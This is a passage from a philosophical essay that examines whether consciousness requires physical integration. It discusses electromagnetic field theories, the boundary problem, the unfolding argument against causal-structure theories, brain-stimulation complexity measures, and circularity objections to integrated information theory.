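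In *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, Jæger and Tveito (2026) simulated single pairs of cells in detail. When one cortical neuron fired, the voltage outside a neighbour one micrometre away changed by about 0.2 millivolts. This could shift the timing of the neighbour's spikes by several milliseconds, but it could make a silent neighbour fire only if the fluid between the cells was 20 to 50 times less conductive than normal.

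Fields therefore do influence neurons, but the slice experiments only weakly support a theory of consciousness. Rebollo and colleagues studied the slow rhythm of deep sleep, when consciousness mostly fades. The second half of the slice also took about 17 seconds to change its pace, whereas experience can change completely in less than a second.

*An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (2014) objects that earlier field theories, including McFadden's, imply that someone could still report an experience generated in a slab of cortex after surgeons had cut all the slab's outgoing connections, because the field would carry the information across the cut. These figures strengthen the objection, since a field that slowly changes the pace of neighbouring tissue is unlikely to convey anything as detailed as a description of a street.

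### Where one field ends

If consciousness is in the field, something must determine where one conscious field stops and the next begins. Fields weaken with distance but have no edge, and McFadden himself says that the universe has a single electromagnetic field. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (*Don't forget the boundary problem!*, 2023) credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed account of this problem, which also arises for other theories. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wondered earlier why unified consciousness appears at the level of his body rather than in a single cell or a political state.

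Gómez-Emilsson and Percy divide the boundary problem into five questions. Why does experience seem to have a sharp edge? Why is a person's experience not that of some smaller part of the brain? Why is it not that of a larger system, such as a choir? Why can't people normally share one another's experiences? How does the boundary stay fairly stable from one moment to the next?

McFadden relies largely on the field weakening with distance. He also applies this to Nagel's surgical patients, whose unity seems to break down although both brain hemispheres are presumably still in one field. He argues that the field is too weak to link the hemispheres unaided. Neurons firing in step have to relay its pattern through the nerve fibres between the hemispheres, and the surgery cuts those fibres. This explains the patients, but it concedes that nerve fibres are responsible for unity between the hemispheres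 in a healthy brain, and by McFadden's own standard, nerve fibres integrate only in time.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for a sharper boundary in the field's topology, the features of its shape that survive stretching and bending. They argue that lines of force that close into loops can enclose a pocket that temporarily exchanges no energy with its surroundings in the same range of frequencies. They identify each such pocket with a conscious perspective. The pocket behind ordinary human experience might be several centimetres across and last a few milliseconds. A succession of these pockets would feel continuous because each includes activity from the brain's short-term memory. They accept that there could be billions of other pockets with a fleeting, rudimentary experience. An advantage of topology is that observers moving at different speeds would agree about it, whereas relativity allows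 them to disagree about which distant events are simultaneous.

Closed field lines probably could not do this. Magnetic lines almost always close, around a toaster's cord as well as around a neuron, and other fields pass through them. Electric lines can also close, but they hardly do so at the slow frequencies of brain rhythms. Models such as Jæger and Tveito's treat the electric field at those frequencies as the gradient of a voltage, which rules out closed lines because the voltage would have to fall all the way around the loop and still return to its starting value.

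Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite knotted beams of light, light trapped by internal reflection and twisted magnetic fields on the Sun. But at the speeds given earlier, a wave with 40 cycles a second would be more than a kilometre long in brain tissue, far too long to form a knot inside a head. The other two examples need matter, such as glass or hot charged gas, to confine the field. They present their proposal as a concept to test, and suggest mapping the brain's field, searching it for closed structures and disrupting these with electromagnetic pulses. If they are right, the disruption should make consciousness briefly disappear rather than only change its content.

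### Adding is not joining

A boundary around a field would not show that its contents form a whole. The field obeys superposition, so the disturbances from different neurons add. In Jæger and Tveito's simulation, the voltage spikes outside two cells roughly doubled when the cells fired together, because their potentials "add up". The interaction contrast is therefore zero, as it is for two lamps in a dark room, and by that test the field alone is an aggregate.

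When waves interfere, they only add together (superposition), and small ripples on a pond pass through each other and carry on unchanged. *The goo that binds us* nevertheless credits superposition with binding the features of an experience together. McFadden similarly describes the field as processing information through interference, and compares two simultaneous thoughts to the ripples from two stones thrown into a pond.

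Energy doesn't add the way field strength does, because it depends on the square of the strength. Two equal fields that reinforce each other have four times the energy of one, not twice. This matters for the philosopher Mostyn Jones, whose theory attributes consciousness to the field's energy. But the choice of scale again creates the interaction, because the strengths of the fields still add, and they determine the energy.

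Joint causation appears when the field reaches a membrane. A neuron that is 0.3 millivolts short of its threshold, with two neighbours each contributing 0.2 millivolts through the field, behaves like the earlier neuron with a threshold of 2. The interaction contrast is zero for the voltage and 1 for the firing, so the joint effect comes from the threshold. The same is true of McFadden's field-based AND gate, where the receiver applies the AND rule. But signals from synapses are subject to the same threshold, so joint causation occurs in the same membrane whether the inputs arrive through the field or through synapses.

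McFadden can reply that "EM fields are always singular". On this view, there is one force at each point, and splitting it into contributions from each neuron is only a way of describing it. This reply has some weight, because physical grounding rules out wholes that depend on how we describe the system, so perhaps it should also rule out parts that do. But the water in a bath filled from two taps is just as undivided, and few people would call it integrated in the sense that matters for consciousness.

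A better reply appeals to the loop between the field and the neurons. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that a structure in the field can act as a unit on its parts, much as a traffic jam, which consists only of cars, limits the speed of every car in it. The experiments on slices support a modest version of this claim. The field changes the voltage of many cells at once, their connections amplify the change, and their altered firing reshapes the field. This loop contains joint causation, but the whole it forms includes the neurons as well as the field. The field is then one route by which neurons act jointly, and a much weaker one than their synapses.

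Quantum entanglement would provide a unity that adding fields together does not. When two particles are entangled, the pair has a complete state but neither particle has one of its own, so no list of separate states describes the pair. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention a proposal that bases consciousness on such states. The main difficulty is keeping enough particles entangled for long enough to account for the richness of experience. In warm tissue, particles constantly interact with their surroundings and become entangled with them, which quickly destroys any entanglement confined to a chosen group. McFadden's discussion of a related quantum effect illustrates this difficulty. Electrons can share information across a single benzene molecule, but sharing it between the molecules of a benzene crystal would require cooling the crystal to nearly absolute zero.

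## Whether consciousness needs physical integration at all

Theories based on joint causation, integrated information and electromagnetic fields give rival accounts of what makes a conscious system one physical whole. Functionalists doubt that consciousness requires such a whole. They define a mental state by its causal role, meaning its relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and makes people wince, worry and seek relief. On this view, a person has all the unity that consciousness needs if what they see and what they hear are available together for speech and decisions, however the brain achieves this.

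### Whether contents must be integrated

Many functionalists still hold that consciousness requires integrated contents. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious only when the system can use it together with other information. Brogaard and colleagues reject even this requirement, arguing that integrated content is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness.

Some of Brogaard and colleagues' evidence that consciousness doesn't require integration comes from experiments with brief displays. Anne Treisman showed people coloured letters for half a second and only afterwards asked them to estimate the proportion of red items, of Os or of red Os. People judged single features well and combinations badly. Neri and Levi showed arrays of small bars for 150 milliseconds. In peripheral vision, people needed much larger bars to spot one that differed in both colour and orientation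 than to spot one that differed in orientation alone. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that people can experience colours and shapes without experiencing them as combined.

People might also have seen the combinations and forgotten them before Treisman asked. The patient D.F. is better evidence, because her condition was lasting. After carbon monoxide poisoning, she could describe colours and short stretches of edge but could not put them together into shapes. Colours and edges can still belong to one experience without forming shapes. In Bayne and Chalmers's terms, D.F. lacked objectual unity but may have had subsumptive unity. Her case counts against Tononi's 2004 remark that nobody can experience colours independently of shapes, but not against the view that consciousness needs physical integration, because a physical whole need not represent its features as belonging to one object.

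Brogaard and colleagues cite I.S., a patient with frontal lobe damage, as evidence against global workspace theory. When asked to draw a square, she kept drawing circles, although she could copy a square placed in front of her. They argue that she was conscious of both the instruction and her drawing but couldn't use the two together. But I.S. also remarked at once that she had made a mistake, and she could hardly have noticed it without comparing the drawing with the instruction. The two contents were therefore available together for speech, if not for drawing, which may be enough to satisfy the theory.

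### Replacing neurons

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out a well-known argument for functionalism in three steps. First, someone swaps one neuron for a chip that does exactly what the neuron did, and the change is so small that the person's consciousness stays the same. Second, they replace the remaining neurons in the same way, one at a time. Third, since the brain's function never changed, the resulting silicon brain must be conscious too.

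The argument's reliance on repetition is open to doubt, because many losses too small to notice could add up. David Chalmers answered that the person's experience would then fade while they sincerely kept saying that nothing had changed. It is hard to believe that someone who reasons normally could be so wrong about their own experience, though it isn't impossible.

Even if the neuron-replacement argument succeeds, it doesn't show that consciousness doesn't need physical integration. In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) distinguish what a network is made of from how its parts connect. Replacing neurons with chips changes only the material. Each chip takes over the connections of the neuron it replaced, so two chips still jointly trigger a third, and signals still loop back. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on joint causation can therefore accept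 that the silicon brain is conscious. Showing that the causal layout doesn't matter would require a case where the wiring changes but the function stays the same.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue against any theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure. Such theories include integrated information theory and Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory. According to Lamme's theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and consciousness begins when signals return from higher areas to lower ones.

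A very small recurrent network shows how unfolding works. Suppose a single unit keeps track of whether it has received an odd number of clicks. At each step it combines its own previous state, *h*ₜ₋₁, with the new input, *x*ₜ, and it turns on if exactly one of them is on. Writing *f* for this rule, its state after three steps is

*h*₃ = *f*(*f*(*f*(*h*₀, *x*₁), *x*₂), *x*₃).

The recurrent network uses one unit three times. An engineer could instead build three units in a row, each of which applies *f* once and passes the result to the next. The row gives the same answer for every sequence of three inputs, but no signal ever returns to where it has been, so its integrated information is zero. For the general case, Doerig and colleagues rely on theorems that recurrent and feedforward networks can each approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Their argument has four premises:

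1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it bases on people's reports.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart without measuring their inner workings.
4. Inner workings cannot serve as a sign of consciousness in advance, because their connection with consciousness is what the science is trying to discover.

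Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or outside science. It is false if the feedforward twin is conscious, and a theorist who says the twin is not conscious is making a claim that no experiment could support.

The first premise is hard to avoid in practice. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) describes how researchers stimulated a blind patient's visual cortex through implanted electrodes. They know that this produced simple visual experiences because the patient reported them.

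Doerig and colleagues imagine a larger implant, a feedforward device that replaces the recurrent areas of the brain that process sound. It receives and sends the same spikes as those areas did, so the rest of the brain is unaffected, and the patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to their ears. One can also insert a highly integrated device into a feedforward network, along with a second device that undoes the first one's changes to the signal. Integrated information can then be as high as one likes, with no change in behaviour. With a suitable device, a system could report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it was experiencing the smell of ham.

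Doerig and colleagues hold that the unfolding argument does not apply to functionalist theories, because unfolding a network preserves its functions. They sketch a workspace without loops, in which each layer copies its contents to the next and other processes can read them at any layer, so the contents are as widely available as in a recurrent workspace.

Defenders of integrated information theory had accepted that feedforward twins exist before the argument appeared. *Consciousness* (2014) calls such networks zombies and concludes that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues repeat that an unconscious feedforward system could do anything a conscious recurrent one does, however complex. The two sides therefore mostly agree about the networks but disagree about what counts as evidence.

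Joint causation differs from integrated information because rewiring a machine cannot always remove it without changing the machine's behaviour. In the earlier task of pressing a button only for a sharp tone together with a soft-edged blob, the press depends on both, so any machine that does the task must contain at least one event that depends on both, even if that event is only the press. But rewiring can change how many other joint effects occur along the way, and where. If only the final joint effect matters for consciousness, joint causation adds little to a description of what the machine does. If the inner effects matter too, joint causation faces the same dilemma as integrated information.

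### Replies to the unfolding argument

One reply is that the feedforward twin of a recurrent network can be too large to build. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains that unrolling a recurrent network makes it much deeper, with many more connections to store, so some recurrent networks have no feedforward replacement that a brain or an engineer could realistically build. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unrolling a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical" resources. That seems too high for the method used on the click counter, which needs one copy of the network per step. With steps of a millisecond, 300 milliseconds would take 300 brains' worth of neurons. The numbers become astronomical if the network is replaced with a table of every possible history of inputs, since 100 on-off inputs over ten steps already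 have about 10³⁰¹ histories. But Doerig and colleagues need only the possibility of a twin, and they think the size of twins explains why real brains, which have to fit inside a skull, have loops.

*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* also points out that the twins behave differently when someone interferes with their parts. If the click counter's single unit gets stuck off, its output stays off. If the second of the three unfolded units gets stuck off, the third still responds to the third click. Doerig and colleagues count brain stimulation as one more input, and for any fixed list of pulses an engineer could design a feedforward network that responds correctly. But no feedforward network could pass every test, because testing each connection in turn would reveal whether there is a loop. Experiments can therefore tell the twins apart. But by the fourth premise a loop is not yet evidence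 of consciousness, so the experiments would not settle which twin is conscious.

The substitution also works for networks that learn, as long as the number of steps is limited. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) cites proofs that a feedforward network with fixed connections cannot stand in for every recurrent network whose connections keep changing. But with that limit, one can treat the connection strengths as part of the state *h* and unfold the formula as before. The twin then has to pass these strengths along as signals, which makes it even larger.

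A more damaging reply is that the argument also counts against theories that explain consciousness by the algorithm a system runs. Usher and colleagues observe that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, just as different wirings can. For example, an algorithm could first add a number to its input and then subtract it again, without changing its behaviour. Ned Block imagined a robot, since nicknamed Blockhead, that behaves like a person but does none of the same thinking, because it looks up every response in an enormous table. If behaviour is the only evidence, no experiment could show that people are conscious because they have a global workspace, rather than because of something they share with Blockhead.

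Doerig's group answered that the table would also realise a workspace if one defines a workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues replied that a workspace and a table are different algorithms that share only their outward behaviour. If sharing that behaviour is enough for the table to count as a workspace, the position is closer to behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave, than to functionalism.

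Kleiner and Hoel (2020) generalize the point in *Falsification and consciousness*. An experiment falsifies a theory if the experience that researchers infer from reports differs from the experience that the theory predicts from the system's inner workings. If a second system gives the same reports but works differently inside, the inference stays the same while the prediction changes, so a theory that was right about the first system is wrong about the second. A theory can avoid this by tying its predictions strictly to reports, but then no mismatch can occur and the theory can't be falsified.

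Hoel extends the dilemma to computational theories. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. If a theory assigns consciousness to a longer program but not to the shortest one, replacing the longer program with the shortest produces a mismatch. If the theory's prediction is the same for every program that computes the function, the prediction depends only on inputs and outputs.

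These results remove the advantage that Doerig and colleagues claim for functionalism. If a theory ties consciousness to a system's internal workings, whether feedback loops or broadcasting, two systems can behave identically while only one has the workings the theory requires. But the fact that functionalism shares this difficulty is not evidence that consciousness needs integration.

Usher and colleagues also dispute that a twin's reports show it is conscious. They think reports are good evidence only under certain conditions, including that the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. A feedforward robot does not, so its claim to be conscious would not refute a theory based on humans. They would test such theories on people, for example by disrupting recurrent processing in part of a volunteer's brain with magnetic pulses and asking whether the volunteer's experience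 changes. If the experience stayed the same, that would count against recurrent processing theory, so the theory is more testable than Doerig and colleagues allow.

A positive result would be harder to interpret, because a pulse that disrupts loops also disrupts their function. To separate the effects of layout and function, researchers would have to change the layout while keeping the function the same, but then the volunteer's reports could not change. Integrated information theory already has this problem in an ordinary brain. According to the theory, disabling neurons that are already silent can change an experience, but if no other neuron fires differently as a result, the person will describe the experience in the same words.

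Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if consciousness can vary without affecting reports, nobody can trust reports of experience, including those on which the axioms of integrated information theory rest. A defender can answer that each person knows the axioms from their own experience and needs no report. That may satisfy the person, but a feedforward twin would defend the axioms in the same words, so the answer gives everyone else little evidence for them.

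### Power grids and gene networks

Even if consciousness needs physical integration, many integrated things seem not to be conscious. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, argue that Φ measures how efficiently a varied network passes information across the whole network. Large power grids, gene regulatory networks, some circuit boards and social networks do this efficiently, so identifying consciousness with Φ means attributing consciousness to them. Merker and colleagues think this refutes the theory, and complain that its supporters welcome the implication. Brogaard and colleagues quote those supporters as saying that the theory is "not at odds with panpsychism".

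Under the theory's exclusion rule, a group is not conscious if its members are more integrated than the group is. This may rule out conscious social networks, but it is less likely to rule out conscious power grids, whose parts are much simpler than people. The theory's defenders can consistently accept that grids are conscious, and Kleiner and Hoel defend this response to some extent. They argue that a strange prediction is evidence against a theory only if there is some independent way to infer what the system experiences, and for a power grid there is none. But the grid cannot support the theory either, because the theory is the only reason to think the grid is conscious.

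The objection works against the claim that integration is sufficient for consciousness, but Manzotti and Chella claim only that it is necessary, and the objection is much weaker against that claim.

### The brain's response to a pulse

Even if twins and power grids cannot settle whether consciousness needs physical integration, human brains might show whether the two go together. The magnetic-pulse experiments described earlier are the best source of evidence, because they intervene in the brain's activity. In 2013 Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues turned the brain's response into a single number, the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, researchers average the responses to many pulses and work out which parts of the cortex responded at each moment. They record the results in a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and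 calculate how far a compression algorithm can shrink it. The table shrinks a lot if the response stays in one place or if every place does the same thing, so a response has to be both widespread and varied to score close to 1.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index in 2016 on 150 people who could say, afterwards if necessary, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones with 100 per cent accuracy. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, so the index does not just track whether people respond to their surroundings. However, the researchers chose the cut-off to fit these same people, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Patients with severe brain injuries were a fairer test. Of 38 who showed minimal signs of consciousness, 36 scored above the cut-off. So did 9 of 43 who showed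 no signs, but their scores could not be checked against their own reports.

The index is evidence about causes, since the pulse produces the response. It shows how far the effects of one disturbance spread and how much they vary, but like the experiments behind it, it does not show that parts of the brain act jointly. If restoring power to a house starts a fan, a radio and a washing machine at different moments, the response is widespread and varied even though the appliances don't affect one another. One patch of cortex could similarly drive many separate chains of neurons, and a feedforward network could also score high. The index is therefore consistent with theories of integration, but it does not measure integration as any of them defines it.

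The evidence linking the index to consciousness is a correlation across human conditions. Doerig and colleagues accept such correlations. They explain them by saying that loops let a brain process information with fewer neurons, and that this processing happens to vary with consciousness. The index alone cannot rule out that explanation. Studies that record brain activity without sending a pulse into the brain show even less about causes. *Illuminating consciousness* mentions brain-imaging evidence that irreducible information rises from coma to waking, and from resting with closed eyes to watching a film. But one can calculate such a quantity, like synergy, from parts that share a cause without affecting one another.

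### The adversarial test of 2025

Integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, which describes how neurons broadcast information, predict different patterns of brain activity. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories and a neutral group agreed beforehand on the design, the predictions and how to interpret the results. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures, such as faces and objects, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors around the head and, in patients who already had them, electrodes inside the skull.

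According to the workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, should "ignite" with a burst of activity when a picture appears and again when it disappears. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture lasted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises where each prediction failed. The prefrontal cortex did not ignite when pictures disappeared, even though the same sites had responded strongly when the pictures appeared. The back of the cortex did not stay synchronised. Integrated information theory did better on two other predictions. The back of the cortex stayed active while the picture was there, and researchers could read the picture's content most easily from activity in that region.

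These findings are correlational, because the experimenters changed what people saw and recorded where activity occurred and how long it lasted, but did not intervene on the brain to find out which parts depended on which. Nobody calculated Φ either. The failed prediction about synchrony is awkward for the theory's supporters, who had agreed to it in advance, but it is weak evidence against causal integration because synchrony is neither necessary nor sufficient for neurons to act jointly. Lasting activity at the back of the cortex is likewise weak evidence for causal integration, since it can also occur without neurons acting jointly. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned on monkeys and mice, in which researchers can interfere with neurons far more directly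 than in people.

### Integration without awareness

Experiments on unconscious perception test whether integration can occur without consciousness. Brogaard and colleagues discuss patients with hemispatial neglect, who are unaware of things on one side after damage to the opposite side of the brain. In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed such a patient two drawings of a house, one with flames coming from its left side. The patient saw no difference, but usually chose the house without flames when asked which she would rather live in. When Bisiach and Rusconi repeated the test, some patients consistently preferred the burning house. A consistent choice either way suggests that the brain registered the flames, but it doesn't require the brain to have combined them with the house into a scene of danger.

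Other researchers have tested whether the brain can combine information unconsciously. In 2011 Liad Mudrik and colleagues showed rapidly changing patterns to one eye, which can keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness for seconds. Pictures containing an object that didn't belong in the scene reached awareness sooner than ordinary ones, as if the brain had unconsciously related the object to its surroundings. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported a similar result for short phrases that made no sense.

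Neither finding has replicated well. Pieter Moors and colleagues repeated the experiment with scenes in 2016 and found no conclusive evidence of the effect. Two years later, Natalie Biderman and Mudrik herself could not reproduce a related result, in which a scene shown too briefly to notice slowed people's responses to the next picture if the scene contained an odd object. Their analysis favoured the absence of an unconscious effect. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues also failed to replicate the result for phrases. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* still holds that some forms of integration occur without awareness, and that may be true of combinations simpler than whole scenes and phrases.

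These experiments test for integrated content, and they detect it only if it affects what people do. A scene could have many joint effects in the visual cortex without changing anyone's response time, so the failed replications don't show that the brain's causal integration stops where awareness does. Deep, dreamless sleep gives much clearer evidence that joint causation can occur without consciousness. Neurons keep firing, and a typical cortical neuron still needs many inputs at nearly the same moment to fire. The sleeping brain therefore has many joint effects, and many small wholes that produce them, though the sleeper is probably not conscious.

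## Whether integration can be defined without presupposing a mind

Manzotti and Chella rule out circularity, which roughly means that someone must be able to apply a definition of integration to a system without first knowing whether the system has a mind. For example, one can say that many neurons in a sleeping brain act jointly without deciding whether the sleeper is conscious. Critics have accused several theories of consciousness of failing this requirement, and joint causation may be circular in its own way.

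A circular definition can be harmless, because two terms can depend on each other and still have definite meanings, just as two unknowns in algebra can have definite values. If *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = 2*x* − 3, each equation mentions both unknowns, but only *x* = 2 and *y* = 1 satisfy them. If instead *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x* − 1, the second equation repeats the first, and *x* could be any number. A circle of definitions is vicious when, like this last pair, it doesn't fix the meanings of its terms. Whether the circle presupposes a mind depends on which terms it contains. Defining wholes in terms of parts and parts in terms of wholes may be a bad way to define wholes, but it doesn't presuppose a mind.

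### From consciousness to integration and back

Jakub Jonkisz (2015), in *Consciousness: individuated information in action*, describes the most direct circle that threatens integrated information theory:

1. Consciousness is integrated information.
2. Integrated information consists of states that are differentiated and unified.
3. For states to be differentiated and unified is for them to be conscious.

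This circle would be vicious, because we would have to know whether a power grid was conscious to find out whether it was integrated. But the calculation of φₛ does not use the third statement. The 1.88 ibits for two copying units came from a table of probabilities and a cut, neither of which requires knowing whether the pair had experiences.

Jonkisz thinks circularity is a problem only for those who hold that all integrated information is conscious. He treats whether a system can integrate information unconsciously as an open, empirical question. He also reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a leading supporter of integrated information theory, came to accept that the brain can do this in at least four kinds of case: when the integration covers a very small stretch of space and time, when the meaning is simple, when the brain need not combine several senses, or when the stimulus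 is already familiar.

Someone who holds that integration and consciousness always go together can still define integration without circularity. All water is H₂O and all H₂O is water, but chemists define H₂O by its atoms, not its wetness. The definitions become circular only if someone uses each side of the identity to define the other. Supporters of integrated information theory would do this if they answered the objection about power grids by saying that a grid can't be integrated because it isn't conscious. They are instead willing to accept that a grid could be conscious, which shows that they don't use their opinions about consciousness to decide what is integrated.

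### Finding a definition and stating it

Tononi still starts from axioms about experience, but using experience to find a definition is different from using it inside the definition. People first told hot from cold by touch, yet physicists now define temperature without mentioning sensations. In the magnetic-pulse experiments, researchers needed people's reports to choose the cut-off of 0.31, but they calculate the index itself from electrode recordings. Similarly, the axioms guide the choice of postulates, but a computer could apply the postulates to a table of probabilities without any information about what experience is like.

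This answers the charge of circularity, but it gives no reason to think that the search ended in the right place. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, point out that the postulates add something to the axioms. One axiom is that experience exists, while the matching postulate is that the physical system has cause-effect power. Supporters leave causation out of the axioms because they can conceive of an experience without it, such as that of a pure red canvas. Moon (2019) also finds the relation between the exclusion axiom and the exclusion postulate unclear. This problem is almost the opposite of circularity, because the postulates add something that the axioms do not support, whereas a circular step would add nothing.

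The search could still become circular if theorists worded their description of experience to suit a physical definition they already had in mind. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, makes a similar complaint about IIT 3.0. One of its axioms was that an experience of pure darkness is what it is because it differs from an immense number of other possible experiences. Cerullo accepts that each experience is unique, but he thinks the rest of the axiom comes from Tononi's view that a system is more conscious the more alternatives it rules out. On that view, a photodiode in a dark room rules out only light, while a person also rules out blue elephants and everything else they could have seen. This is a theory of why the person is conscious, not something they notice in the dark, and if the axiom already contains the theory, deriving the theory from the axiom proves nothing.

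IIT 4.0 says only that each experience is a specific one, which removes the comparison Cerullo objected to. His objection to the axiom of integration still has force. He argues that the axiom confuses integration with what phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, call the unity of consciousness. This would be an instance of the shift between senses of "integration" described earlier.

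Cerullo also reports the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's suspicion that Tononi added exclusion ad hoc, to avoid implying that the United States is conscious. If so, an opinion about consciousness did shape the definition. That would be a fault in how Tononi arrived at the definition, but it would not put consciousness into the definition itself, because the rule applies to any system regardless of why he added it. Schwitzgebel applies it to a case Tononi never intended, in which a person loses consciousness because a tiny organism has become part of their brain.

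Cerullo uses Tononi's method to build a rival theory, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, to show how little the method restricts the outcome. He declares it self-evident that consciousness is related to information travelling in feedback loops. He then defines Omicron as the information circulating in the whole system minus what circulates in a minimal partition of it. A photodiode has no Omicron because it sends nothing round a loop. A person looking into a dark room has a great deal, because signals circulate between the cortex and the thalamus. The rival theory predicts that the cerebellum is not conscious, and that cutting the connection between the hemispheres produces two conscious systems, since each hemisphere keeps its own loops. Tononi cites both predictions in support of his own theory, and Cerullo concludes that a trivial theory explains them equally well.

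Cerullo gives no formula for circulating information, so nobody can compare the two theories in detail. If he did, their predictions might well differ, since a long ring of copying units would presumably keep more information in circulation than a pair does, but its φₛ is no higher. The rival theory therefore doesn't show that integrated information theory is untestable, though it does show that the evidence from split brains and the cerebellum supports the importance of loops in general rather than Φ in particular.

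Signorelli and colleagues would still start from experience, but more rigorously. They propose using trained interviewers to collect descriptions of experience from many people and then looking for common features, instead of relying on the introspection of a few theorists. Bayne would give up axioms. According to the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, he would begin with a cluster of properties that tend to occur together and look for the causal mechanism that explains why. Integrated information could still turn out to be that mechanism. This approach allows later findings to correct the initial description, as when biologists discovered that whales are not fish. Agreement between the theory and the description is then stronger evidence, because it was not guaranteed in advance.

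### Information and causation

Another alleged circle contains no mental terms. Sánchez-Cañizares (2023), in *Integrated Information is not Causation*, mentions an objection by Matthew Baxendale and Garrett Mindt, which also forms a chapter of Mindt's *Reducing Uncertainty* (2019). They argue that integrated information theory defines information and causation through each other. In outline:

1. A system has causal power to the extent that it has integrated information.
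2. A system has integrated information to the extent that its states make a causal difference to it.

The circularity is a problem when supporters try to prove that a whole has causal power beyond that of its neurons. Grouping a network's elements into larger units can raise its integrated information (Φ), but this proves that the larger units have more causal power only if higher Φ means more causal power, which is what supporters need to show.

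Mindt recommends separating the two ideas and adopting an interventionist account of causation, which defines causes by what interventions would change. The theory's calculations already allow this, because the number of bits summarises the results of interventions, and those results do not depend on that number.

Interventionism is also slightly circular, because an intervention is itself a cause. Putting tape over a photodiode is a good test of whether the photodiode affects its pixel only if doing so does not change the pixel in some other way, for example because the experimenter's thumb presses on the memory chip. Ruling this out requires causal knowledge about thumbs and chips, but not about the photodiode's effect on the pixel. Each causal claim depends on others, but together they exclude most possibilities, as the equations with a single solution do. An intervention does not require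 a mind, since a falling leaf could cover the photodiode as well as an experimenter could.

### The observer

The philosopher John Searle's objection does involve a mind:

1. Integration is the integration of information.
2. A physical state carries information only relative to an observer.
3. An observer is conscious.

Searle argues that information cannot explain consciousness because it is "only information relative to a consciousness" (quoted by Jonkisz). Koch and Tononi reply that by "information" they mean differences that make a difference to the system itself. Jonkisz agrees with them on this point. He thinks Searle relies on an everyday notion of information, as in the thought that Obama is president, while their theory uses a formal one.

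Information can be relative to something without being relative to a mind. In 2018, Manzotti and Chella denied that information is a physical thing, partly because one can calculate the capacity of a CD-ROM only if one knows what sort of player will read it. But a CD player has no mind, so the disc's capacity relative to a player is a fact about two machines. Manzotti himself insists that existing relative to an object does not mean existing relative to a subject. The example therefore shows that information can depend on a reader, but Searle's argument requires that it depend on a mind.

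Searle's objection is stronger when it concerns the choice of states. Suppose that units A and B copy each other perfectly at each step. Someone could record A and D instead of A and B, where D is whether the two units differ. Either record can be worked out from the other. D never changes, because units that differ swap states and still differ, while units that agree go on agreeing. A flips at each step if D is "yes" and stays the same if D is "no". IIT 4.0 gives the system 2 ibits of integrated information when it is described as A and B, because each variable affects the other, but zero when it is described as A and D, because influence between the variables runs only from D to A.

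There are physical reasons to prefer the description that uses A and B. Without them, only an observer's preference would favour one description, and Searle would be right. A and B are switches in two different places, and one can flip either one alone. To change A without changing D, one has to flip both. A definition could include a rule that favours variables like A and B, and a machine could follow it. The rule would be an extra assumption about which physical quantities are basic, but it would not mention minds.

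A further objection arises from the theory's own literature. Albantakis and others, as quoted by Signorelli and colleagues, write that something exists physically if it can take and make a difference "as judged by a conscious observer/manipulator". The theory would then be circular, because it would explain consciousness in terms of physical things that are themselves explained by what a conscious being can detect. The remark is harmless if it is only about method. A geologist has to be conscious to weigh a rock, but the rock's mass does not consist in the geologist's judgement.

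Some statements by the theory's supporters, however, concern what exists and not only method. According to Signorelli and colleagues, the theory implies that a physical thing exists only if it is conscious, belongs to something conscious, or is something that a conscious being observes or manipulates. The Brains Blog's *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II* quotes a preprint by Tononi, Koch and others: "the neurons of my complex cannot also exist". The post interprets the preprint as making conscious minds the foundation of the rest of reality.

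Signorelli and colleagues object that this reverses the usual direction of explanation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and the structure of H₂O explains the properties of water. In both cases, the more fundamental thing explains the less fundamental one. In integrated information theory, physical structure explains experience even though experience is more fundamental. These two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because being more fundamental is not the same relation as explaining. But neurons can hardly be what minds ultimately consist of if they need minds to exist.

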